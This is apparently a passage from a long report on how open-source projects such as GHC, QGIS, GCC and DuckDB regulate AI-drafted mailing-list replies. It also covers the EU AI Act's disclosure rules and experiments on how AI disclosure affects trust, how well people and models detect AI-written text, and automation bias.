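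The oldest survey, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), looked for disclosures of AI use, whether or not a rule required them. The researchers searched commit messages, code comments and documentation in 14,785 repositories for mentions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and found 1,292 admissions in 156 of them. One repository supplied 1,000, all commit messages that reused machine-written descriptions. The researchers did not search emails, so they could not have found admissions there. They also collected 13 texts that regulate or recommend AI use. One, from the messaging project turms, discouraged ChatGPT answers in discussions on the grounds that they showed a lack of critical thinking and responsibility. The sample dates from February 2024, so at least one project objected to machine-drafted replies more than two years before Kozlowski's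 complaint.

### Rules that reach replies

Some projects have rules for correspondence or have proposed them, and two of the proposals come from communities that use mailing lists. In June 2026, in the thread *Tightening AI submission policy?*, developers of QGIS, a mapping program, debated extending their AI policy to mailing lists. In *Documentation*, posted on 4 August 2026, Ross (2026) proposed a rule for Spectrum, an operating system whose developers review patches by email.

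| Approach | Project | What the rule says about correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | DuckDB, a database | People must write their own comments |
| Ban | Zig, a programming language | No LLM-generated content, "whether it be code or prose" |
| Mandatory disclosure | Spec Kit, a programming toolkit | Contributors must disclose AI-generated responses and comments |
| Mandatory disclosure | Ghostty, a terminal program | Contributors must disclose all AI use, and must review and edit AI text before posting it |
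| Disclosure, with prose discouraged | Spectrum (proposed) | Contributors should mark LLM output and answer questions in their own words |
| Responsibility | QGIS (proposed) | Authors should fully understand the messages they send |
| Permission | Directus, a content-management system | AI may help "draft, refine, or translate" communication |

The table omits voluntary disclosure because the clearest example, from the Python project, concerns pull requests rather than mailing list replies. The project appreciates disclosure in a pull request's description but doesn't require it.

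The bans are hard to apply. Under DuckDB's policy, maintainers may hide comments "believed to be written by AI" without notice, but they would have to base that belief mostly on style. A ban also removes any reason to disclose, because admitting that an LLM wrote a comment means admitting to breaking the rule. The main advantage of a ban is that it is simple, so a newcomer can't misunderstand what the project wants.

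Spectrum's proposal explains its reasons better than most. It says contributors should clearly mark non-trivial LLM output because people and LLMs tend to make different mistakes. It discourages LLM prose as wordy and says that false assumptions are harder to spot in it. On replies, Ross points out that reviewers can ask an LLM themselves, and that when they ask a contributor, they want "that contributor's answer, not an LLM's".

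Under this rule, labelling a machine-drafted answer would tell the reviewer where it came from but would not give them what they had asked for. Ross's argument is strongest for questions about why the contributor chose a design. It is weaker if the contributor's LLM wrote the patch and still has the earlier conversation, including the failed attempts, because the reviewer's LLM has none of that. Even then, the contributor could report the model's output and add their own view, as SeongJae Park does with Sashiko's reviews.

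Ross deliberately left the wording a little loose so that people would follow its spirit, and could imagine cases where sharing LLM prose would be useful. Loose wording may suit a project as small as Spectrum, where Ross could cc almost everyone who had recently posted to the list. It would be riskier on the kernel's lists, where strangers write to each other every day and the word "should" has already caused arguments.

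In the QGIS thread, one developer described a recent exchange on another project's list. Someone had asked a difficult question and received several accurate answers from people, followed by a very long reply that looked authoritative but was wrong. The developer thought an LLM had "pretty obviously" written it. The only evidence given was the reply's length, manner and errors, and the sender's account is missing. The proposed remedy would require authors to fully understand their mailing-list and chat messages, just as they must understand their code, and it doesn't depend on whether the accusation was correct.

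Another message in the QGIS thread proposes a sharper rule, under which people could consult an LLM and then write an email containing none of its text, but would be prohibited outright from feeding someone else's question into an LLM and posting the result. The rule does not separately address a reply drafted entirely by an LLM and approved by a person who knows the subject and agrees with every sentence. Taken literally, the prohibition covers that case, but the complaint that prompted the debate was about a wrong answer.

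The same thread quotes a policy, apparently that of the mapping library GDAL, which makes people responsible for "every line of code, comment, or mailing list interaction they initiate". Its disclosure clause is narrower. Contributors must indicate LLM use through a ticket label, a comment or a commit message, and explain who or what wrote each part. The clause doesn't mention emails, although they could carry the same explanation. The policy also treats very wordy messages as a sign of LLM use unless they are labelled otherwise, and lets maintainers ignore them. A developer who naturally writes at length would therefore have to declare that no LLM was involved.

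A message in *The Slopification of the CCG* (April 2026), on a World Wide Web Consortium group's mailing list, argued that meaning can change twice if the sender uses an LLM to approximate what they mean and the recipient uses one to summarise it. A disclosure would warn the recipient about the first change, but it would not help much if they never read the original.

### Rules that stop at the patch

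Several of the strictest policies are mainly about copyright. QEMU, an emulator project that takes patches by email, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". According to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) rejects copyright-significant material from LLMs even if a person has rewritten it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 15 lines of code or text and dates the announcement to 29 July. GCC maintainers may still accept LLM-written test cases, and developers may use LLMs to find and report bugs.

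These rules have little to do with an ordinary reply, because it doesn't become part of the program. But reviewers often write a few lines of code in an email to show what they mean, and the contributor copies them into the next version. If an LLM wrote those lines and the reviewer didn't say so, the contributor may unknowingly break the project's ban. A project that cares about the origin of its code has a reason to want disclosure in replies that contain code, even if it doesn't care how the rest of the reply was written.

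Git's developers began discussing a rule on a mailing list in June 2025 with a proposal to forbid AI-generated changes, and by October were considering a milder section for the contribution guide. Couder (2025), in *SubmittingPatches*, quotes a message in which Elijah Newren objected to a strict ban by pointing to his own work. In 2023 Newren had submitted AI-assisted corrections to Git's documentation. He had disclosed the AI use in the cover letter, checked each change by hand and discarded many, and the project had accepted the rest. "If any use of AI is bad, do we need to revert that series?" he asked. Christian Couder, who was drafting the section, called this a good example of why the project should not ban all AI use.

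Newren disclosed his AI use though no rule required it, and he told reviewers what they would want to know about his checks. This is one favourable case involving a well-known developer's patches, so it can't show that strangers would get the same reception.

Projects that require disclosure differ on its form. Apache Kafka, which moves data between systems, asks for a line in the commit message such as Co-authored-by or Generated-by. Requests, a popular Python library, makes contributors remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author. RustPython, a Python interpreter, requires contributors to state the tool's name and how much it did in both the commit message and the pull request. Hora and colleagues counted 122 such requirements, of which 56 are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the tool's name, 16 for the extent of its use and 9 for the model's version. Of these,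 only a description would help much in a mailing-list reply, because the sender can use it to say which claims they checked.

### Translation and grammar

Few of these rules cover language help. Directus expressly allows AI to translate or refine a message. Avalonia, a toolkit for building user interfaces, goes further. Its guide, collected by Xiao and colleagues, suggests that contributors whose first language isn't English consider using ChatGPT to write their pull request descriptions. Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, exempts routine grammar and spelling corrections from its disclosure rule.

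Spectrum's draft had no such exception. Within a few hours, Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, replied by asking, "What about LLM translation and LLM spelling/grammar checkers?" Under the word "non-trivial", a corrected comma would probably be exempt, but it's unclear whether a translation would be. If the project discourages LLM prose, a developer who thinks in another language could read the rule as discouraging them from taking part.

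An exception for language help would protect these developers, but people could stretch it to cover whole paragraphs expanded from rough notes. A rule could instead exempt edits that don't change the sender's claims or reasons, and ask for a short note when someone has used a translation they can't check. Readers would then know to ask the sender about a technical term that looks odd, and the note wouldn't suggest that AI had done the sender's thinking.

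### The GHC debate on honest disclosure

In July 2026 the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language, argued for weeks on their mailing list about an LLM policy. Simon Peyton Jones (2026), one of the compiler's leading developers, posted a draft on 10 July, after an earlier discussion about banning LLM contributions. The draft was mostly about merge requests, GHC's equivalent of patches. An early version required contributors to declare LLM use and said the project strongly preferred code and documentation written by people.

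In a message of 16 July, an experienced contributor who uses LLMs objected to that combination. The contributor accepted labelling, full responsibility and high standards, but not a policy that ranks people by how they work. Reviewers usually can't tell from a patch whether an LLM helped, so someone who says nothing gets the normal treatment, while someone who admits it joins the less-preferred group and may face stricter review or find that nobody wants to review the patch. The contributor compared this to a project that prefers patches written in one text editor and makes users of a rival editor declare themselves.

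Supporters of the rule replied that developers had always been expected to say when they copied code from elsewhere, even if they had checked it carefully. The label gives a reviewer context, and the draft didn't tell anyone to reject a labelled patch. Julian Ospald, a developer wary of LLMs, granted that the project couldn't force people to disclose. He wanted it to require labels, assume good faith and ask people to correct false labels.

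The comparison with copied code is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't address the incentive problem, since nobody had proposed ranking people who copy from websites below everyone else. Teo Camarasu, another developer, later wrote that the main reason people wanted labels was to review LLM-generated code "with an extra keen eye". Closer review is fair if LLM code needs different checks, and a careful contributor might welcome it. But the label penalizes honesty when it makes readers think less of equally good work, an effect that experimenters have tried to measure.

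Some projects try to penalize concealment instead. The Deno project, which develops software for running JavaScript programs, promises that contributors won't be penalized for using AI, but warns that "PRs will be rejected if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". This gives people a better reason to disclose than a policy that prefers human work. But under this rule, a contributor who used no AI can have a patch rejected because a maintainer dislikes its style.

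Peyton Jones removed the preference from a revised draft on 21 July and tried to keep the policy neutral about whether LLMs are good or bad, but he kept the declaration. Semen Trygubenko, who develops scientific software, proposed deleting that too. He argued that the declaration adds no quality when contributors are conscientious, because they already understand the code, and that contributors willing to evade the rules will leave it out.

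An infrequent contributor answered him with an argument that applies even better to replies. A reader who finds a strange sentence in a discussion may spend a long time working out who has misunderstood what, and then write a careful response. That effort is wasted if the sentence is generated nonsense that nobody ever thought. Trygubenko's objection doesn't answer this argument, because the declaration would be useful to a reader even if it did nothing for the code. But the declaration still depends on people being honest, and an LLM can also express something the sender does think.

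The draft's clause on communication read "you must not relay AI-generated text as a substitute for your own judgment". Trygubenko proposed replacing it with a rule that allowed machine help if senders had read and understood the message, adopted it as their own position and could defend it. They would also have to identify raw machine output. The infrequent contributor doubted that requiring senders to be able to defend a message meant much, since someone with an LLM can "discuss and defend" anything indefinitely. David Hildenbrand had feared that kernel contributors who couldn't explain their code would do the same.

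### Suspicion within the debate

The discussion soon turned to its own emails. On 21 July the infrequent contributor complained of having to read far more LLM-generated text than they wanted, with the same points repeated and "padded out in length". They said that a note at the end of a 792-word email had confirmed this. They also worried that a few people with LLMs could change the policy through word count alone. The experienced contributor asked whether the complaint was about their emails.

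One of that contributor's long emails ended with a disclosure that assistive tools had rephrased parts of the text and that the sender had reviewed every suggested change. This is about as much as any of the rules above would require. If the complaint was about this email, an honest disclosure became evidence for it, as the contributor had warned. But the complaint was also about length and repetition, which anyone could check by reading the thread, and which would have been annoying even without an LLM.

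Five days later the infrequent contributor called a table and some bullet points in another email "LLM-generated" and said that they almost exactly repeated an earlier message. The only evidence for this accusation was the format and the repetition. In the published answer, the accused contributor neither confirmed nor denied it, but asked whether the accuser regarded LLM-assisted work as unacceptable even when it met every requirement of the policy. Between the accusation and that answer, they had mockingly disclosed that an assistive tool had changed one word of an email. The mock disclosure illustrated a real problem, because a rule that covers every use would fill the archive with similar ones.

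Language had been part of the quarrel from the start. On 11 July the same contributor had objected that the first draft ignored people who write English as a second language. Wolfgang Jeltsch replied that such people might leave LLMs to improve their texts and never learn to write better ones. The contributor called this gatekeeping and, after a bad-tempered exchange, suggested that perhaps they themselves should have used a tool to understand and answer Jeltsch. Developers may well improve by writing without help, but it is less clear why they should have to practise in a discussion about a compiler.

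On 28 July, after two days of talking by video, the experienced contributor and Ospald published *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* (2026). The contributor was a leading critic of the original policy, and Ospald, one of the firmest opponents of LLMs, had by then called for a complete ban. They agreed to require clear attribution of LLM-generated content and listed "feeding someone's email into an LLM to generate an answer" as an inappropriate use. They did not specify whether this includes a sender who has thought through the answer and lets an LLM phrase it.

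Camarasu opposed adopting it in place of a policy. He thought the examples of inappropriate use were "extremely controversial" and very difficult for reviewers to detect. Ospald answered that it was never meant to replace a contribution policy and that he and his co-author would more likely adopt it for themselves. In early August another developer said he supported both texts and that declaring LLM use was "literally the least I could do".

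### A person must press send

In February 2026 Jeremy Schneider proposed that a human must always press send, a rule that avoids most of these arguments about wording. Of the five levels of AI use, it permits everything up to the approved full draft and excludes the unattended agent. It does not require senders to disclose that they used AI.

Many projects, including the kernel, already have similar rules for code. Hora and colleagues found 26 cases in which a policy bans autonomous agents, including some policies that otherwise welcome AI. Schneider's version has two advantages. It applies equally to patches, bug reports and replies, and developers can tell at once whether they are following it.

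Requiring a person to press send doesn't ensure that the person pays attention to the message. If Sasha Levin pressed send on the AUTOSEL explanations he hadn't read, he followed the rule, but the recipients were no better off. The rule does ensure that somebody decided to send each message, which limits volume and leaves a person accountable for it. To support the claim that disclosure is unnecessary, the rule would also have to require that the person has read and understood the text.

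Applied strictly, the rule would also stop Sashiko from posting reviews that some maintainers asked for. The rule makes more sense for messages sent under a person's name. A project could let openly labelled bots post where maintainers want them.

### The human-review exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act resembles the case for a human check. It requires people and organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose it if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's 2025 plan to simplify the act proposed giving some AI companies extra time to meet a separate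 duty, in Article 50(2), to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

Article 50(4) probably does not cover an ordinary list reply. An explanation of a driver's locking scheme is publicly archived, but its author wrote it to persuade a reviewer, and few people would call it a matter of public interest. The act also excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion could apply to a hobbyist, but hardly to an engineer who answers reviewers as part of a job. It is less clear whether it applies to unpaid maintainers of widely used software.

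A security advisory is a better candidate. If a project uses an LLM to draft a warning about a serious flaw in software that hospitals and banks run, and posts it to a public list, it is informing the public about something that plainly matters to them. Jeremy Stanley has said that maintainers already use LLMs to write advisories. If a member of the security team reviews the text and the project takes editorial responsibility, the exemption should apply and the advisory needs no label. If an agent posts it without review, the exemption does not apply.

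The act does not define editorial responsibility or specify how thorough the review must be. On an unmoderated list, the administrator only forwards what arrives, so that responsibility most naturally falls to the sender. A quick glance by someone who doesn't understand the flaw would be a poor basis for claiming the exemption, though outsiders could rarely tell that the review was so brief.

Opponents of disclosure on mailing lists could fairly cite this exemption as a precedent. European lawmakers decided that some published text needs no disclosure if it has been reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for it. They were thinking of readers who want reliable information and can hold a publisher to account for it. A maintainer who questions a contributor also wants to know what that person understands. The exemption is therefore a better model for advisories and announcements than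 for answers in a code review. It limits only a legal duty, so a project can still ask for more.

Two other parts of Article 50 are more relevant to agents and drafts. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that argues with reviewers from a developer's personal address would defeat the purpose of this rule. However, the duty falls on the provider, who may have built a general email assistant that a user then used on a mailing list. A developer who builds such an agent and runs it under their own name might count as the provider.

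Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, where technically feasible. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, which is close to the exemption that second-language writers want from project rules. Marks stored alongside the text would disappear when a developer pastes it into a plain-text email. A statistical pattern in the choice of words could survive pasting, but it would be hard to detect in a short technical reply, and heavy editing would weaken it further.

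## Experiments on disclosure, detection and human checking

Psychologists can test the GHC contributor's prediction that labels would hurt honest people. They can also test some developers' claim that they can recognise an LLM's prose, and others' belief that a person's approval makes a draft safe to send. Most of the relevant experiments used managers, students or paid online participants, and only a few involved code.

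### What disclosure does to trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

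Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Careful senders may therefore lose trust by saying "I have checked this", the disclosure that list members would most like to see. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted in much the same way. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector, though Ober gives no figure for the difference.

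In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (2026, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The sample is small and a dismissal letter is an unusually sensitive thing to draft with AI, but a repeat of the experiment gave the same pattern.

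Schilke and Reimann explain the drop as a series of reactions. Readers find the use of AI unusual for the job, so they look more closely, and the director then seems less committed to his work and less sincere. If this is right, the drop should be smaller where AI use becomes normal. It may already seem more normal to kernel developers than to warehouse workers judging a director's letter.

Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States about the use of AI in office email (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring*). Each participant considered one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team. The versions differed in how much of the text AI had written and whether the participant or a supervisor had sent it. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*,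 83% thought the supervisor was sincere when AI had helped a little, but only 40 to 52% did when it had helped a lot. The share who found the supervisor's message professional fell from 95% to between 69 and 73%.

In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says that a little editing carries "almost no penalty". This can be consistent with the Arizona result on proofreading, because Cardon and Coman compared light help with heavy help, while Schilke and Reimann compared admitting to proofreading with saying nothing. A developer who discloses grammar correction could lose a little trust and still keep far more than one who discloses a full draft.

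The congratulatory email is more like a kernel contributor's thanks to a reviewer than a defence of a locking scheme. In other research, Cardon found that workers tolerate AI in routine, factual messages but resent it where they expect emotional effort. Participants also judged their own use of AI more leniently than a supervisor's. They assumed that they would read their own drafts carefully and that the supervisor had not. Senders who share this bias will underestimate how much their readers mind.

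In both studies the researchers told readers about the AI. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, examined what happens when readers have to guess whether someone has used AI. They paired 438 paid online participants for a short text conversation about a policy issue and randomly gave some of them "smart replies", the ready-made answers that a mail program offers. Afterwards each person rated their partner and estimated how often the partner had used smart replies.

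The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less close they felt to them, whether or not the suspicion was correct. Actual use, however, made partners seem more cooperative, probably because the suggestions were so cheerful. Suspicion and actual use were only weakly related (r = 0.22), so people's suspicions were often wrong. Smart replies are a few words long and the system that wrote them predates ChatGPT, so the effects may not be the same size for a four-paragraph email. Even so, the study gives reason to worry that developers who naturally write in a polite, slightly formal style will be wrongly suspected of using AI and judged less favorably for it.

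Disclosure does not always lower trust. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, a study of 887 working adults, Coman and Cardon found that people viewed AI-generated messages favourably whether or not they were told about the AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that in advertising, disclosure sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment with summaries of research papers in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Readers rated summaries written by a person and edited by an LLM as the clearest.

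That last result may fit mailing lists better than the Arizona experiments do, because list members are already suspicious. In Schilke and Reimann's experiment, a sender who did not disclose AI use got the trust people give when they are not thinking about AI. Kozlowski no longer gives long, polite replies that trust, so a developer who sends him one has less to lose by disclosing AI use. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which the penalty for AI text appeared when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and machine writing, which is what kernel lists contain.

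The amount of detail in a disclosure can also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared three versions of news articles. For lifestyle articles, readers' average trust score was 9.94 with no disclosure, 10.16 with one line about AI and 9.18 with a detailed account. For political articles, the three scores were almost equal. A detailed note would help a maintainer most, because it can name the claims that the sender has not checked, but the sender may lose more trust than with a bare label.

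None of these experiments shows that the lower trust is a mistake. Schilke and Reimann kept the letter the same and changed only what readers knew, so the readers who trusted the director more knew less about him. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers trusted a text equally with or without an AI label but thought the labelled writers were less qualified and less hard-working. On a mailing list, the judgement about effort is sometimes correct and useful. A maintainer who learns that a model drafted the defence of a patch should be less sure that the contributor understands it. Lower trust is unfair to a contributor who worked out the answer and used the model only for English, or when it leads the maintainer to stop reading a correct argument.

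Developers who know each other have more information to judge by than participants reading about an invented director. When Elijah Newren disclosed AI help with his corrections to Git's documentation, reviewers could weigh that against years of his work. A newcomer has no such record, so the label may be most of what a reviewer knows about them. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much disclosure hurts established developers and are more accurate for newcomers.

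### Can readers tell?

The best-known test of whether readers can recognise AI-written text is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022). Its 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, and tried to identify the ones an AI system had written. In the main experiments they were right 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they had been right helped much.

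The participants agreed with one another more than chance would explain, so they were relying on the same bad clues. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual phrases as signs of a machine, although texts with these features were more often human. They took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human, although these were equally common in both kinds of text. When the researchers selected machine-written profiles with the features people associate with humans, readers judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that humans had written.

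These models were much weaker than today's, and dating profiles differ from technical arguments about interrupts. But similar clues appear in mailing-list discussions. A missing preposition counted against the newcomer in one LLM analysis during the March 2026 dispute, and "I tested this on two boards" is persuasive partly because it is in the first person.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report a similar failure with news. Their 1,054 participants rated how likely it was that a person had written each text, and the average ratings for human and machine texts were almost identical (d = 0.04). This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the texts came from machines, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 ratings,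 but the paper reports 2,318.

Knowing a subject well evidently doesn't teach people to recognise AI-written text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection studies, includes several with professional readers. In one, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human passages for AI. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish an AI's advice from an expert's.

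People who often write with LLMs might be better at recognizing LLM-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge English magazine and news articles, half of them written by LLMs. The four who rarely or never wrote with LLMs identified 57% of the LLM-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The five who often wrote with LLMs identified 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one article out of 300.

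Many kernel developers use LLMs every day, so some may be as good as those five. However, the researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all native English speakers who edited or wrote for a living. A developer who uses a model for code gets less practice with its prose. One of the five did very well at first, but caught none of the machine-written articles after the researchers switched to a newer model and disguised its style. Accusers on mailing lists also usually act alone, without four other readers who can outvote a mistaken judgment.

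Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale of one to five, the readers who performed at chance rated their confidence at 4.03 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* suggests that this is because hardly anyone has taken a rigorous test of this skill, so nothing corrects their impression of it. Maintainers rarely get that correction either, because most disputes end without anyone learning who wrote the message.

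### Asking one LLM about another

Kozlowski and Stoakes both supported their suspicions with an LLM's analysis. n8programs points out in *AI Has an Eye for AI* that an LLM has no memory of having written a text, so it can't recognise its own work as a person would and has to judge by style and content. Until recently, LLMs did this badly. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o about the articles in their study, it caught 71% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. When they told a newer model, o1-Pro, to disguise its style as it wrote, GPT-4o caught only 7% of its articles.

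Language models have quickly become better at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt, asking who had written each document's prose and who had supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (from 2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (from November 2026) 94%. On the full collection of more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, did equally well.

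| Who judged | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People who rarely write with LLMs (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | About 52% |
| University lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | 57% | 36% |
| People who often write with LLMs (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | About 4% |
| GPT-4o, simply asked (Russell and colleagues) | 71% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, simply asked (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% |

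The rows come from different collections of texts, so small differences between them mean little. The rate of false accusations matters more than it may seem. On a hypothetical list where models drafted 100 of 1,000 replies, a maintainer who checked them all with GPT-4o would catch 71 and wrongly accuse about 60 of the other 900 senders, so nearly half of the accusations would be false. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Even at that higher rate, a maintainer using it would catch 97 and wrongly accuse four or five senders.

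Dismissing every LLM's verdict as guesswork is therefore out of date. In May 2026, readers accused the winner of a short-story prize of using AI, and many people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude about it. Desai and colleagues think Granta asked only a few months too early. The writer was cleared of misconduct, which is a reason for caution before posting such a verdict under someone's name. The analyses that Stoakes and Kozlowski quoted date from that same spring, before the strongest of these models came out.

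Email is also harder to judge than the texts in these tests. The documents averaged 751 words, while a reply on a kernel list may contain two sentences between quoted lines of code, or only "looks good to me", which gives any detector very little evidence. Length mattered in a related test, in which Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote private peer reviews. It named the writer for 68% of full reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries, although those came from just two people. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found a similar pattern with human judges, who could not tell an LLM's decision from a person's in most of its games but usually did better than chance once they saw the written reasons.

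A detector may correctly label a reply as machine prose without showing whether a person supplied the ideas. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as machine prose if it had passed through an LLM, and the lightest edits in one of their collections changed a median of 2% of the words. By that standard, a developer who uses an LLM to translate a reply or fix its grammar has sent machine prose. They separately tested whether the ideas came from a person or a model, which is closer to what a maintainer wants to know. When people had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. If that held for technical email, a maintainer could distinguish a translated reply from one whose ideas came from a model, but nobody has tested it there.

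Inaccurate detectors have harmed non-native English writers most. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors flagged predictable wording, which is common in writing by people with a limited vocabulary. The newest detectors make far fewer mistakes overall, but an average error rate doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes still fall mostly on non-native writers.

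Anyone who uses a model to judge whether a message is AI-written should give it the whole message, use a neutral question and ask for the evidence before the verdict, which raised accuracy in the tests. They should also read the evidence, because Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before LLMs existed as proof that a text was human. When it used this reasoning on texts that expressed human ideas in machine prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. A strong verdict is a fair reason to ask the sender a private question, but it can't show whether the sender read, understood or agreed with the draft.

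### Why voluntary disclosure will be patchy

Suppose a sender cares only about reputation. Let D be the damage from disclosing, E the greater damage from being exposed by someone else, and p the chance of exposure. Staying silent does less damage on average whenever p × E is less than D. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, for example, silence is better for the sender's reputation unless the chance of exposure is above one half. For a single email the chance is surely far lower, since most readers can't tell that AI drafted it and few run detectors.

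The risk of exposure adds up for a developer who sends undisclosed AI drafts every week. If each draft has a 2% chance of exposure and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in 50 drafts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Public archives add to the risk because a message that fooled everyone in 2024 can still be checked with a 2026 model, and detection became much better in between. A regular contributor who plans to stay in the project for ten years therefore has a selfish reason to disclose that someone who posts once does not.

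Many people don't calculate like this. Some disclose on principle, and others say nothing because nobody told them about the rule. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers, whose reasons for not disclosing included having judged their own use appropriate and thinking AI too normal to mention. Participants in the design sessions behind *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify it. The kernel's experience with its Assisted-by tag is consistent with this.

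Compulsory disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem. Schilke and Reimann warn that a mandate without strong enforcement penalizes the people who comply. Mailing lists can't enforce much, so reducing the penalty for disclosure is more promising. A project can tell reviewers not to hold language help against anyone, and its senior developers can disclose their own use first. Schilke and Reimann also suggest presenting AI use as a normal part of the role. That would reduce the penalty, but it would also make disclosure less likely to prompt some reviewers to look more carefully.

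### Does a human check catch errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It produces two kinds of error. A developer can approve a false sentence because the model wrote it, or fail to notice that the draft leaves a reviewer's second question unanswered because nothing on the screen flags the omission.

Psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor the gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that both groups could see on the screen, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

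Experts working with LLMs show a similar weakness. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got sound advice. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore ChatGPT's advice. The sample is small, but like maintainers, the doctors knew enough to see that the advice was wrong.

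Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 management consultants. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those using GPT-4. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but they still get others wrong, and the consultants failed to recognize when they were working on a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong.

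Perry and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with code in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, which gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. The assistant was an early one, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current AI code. The false confidence is more relevant to replies, because a developer who feels sure of a draft has little reason to check it against the source file.

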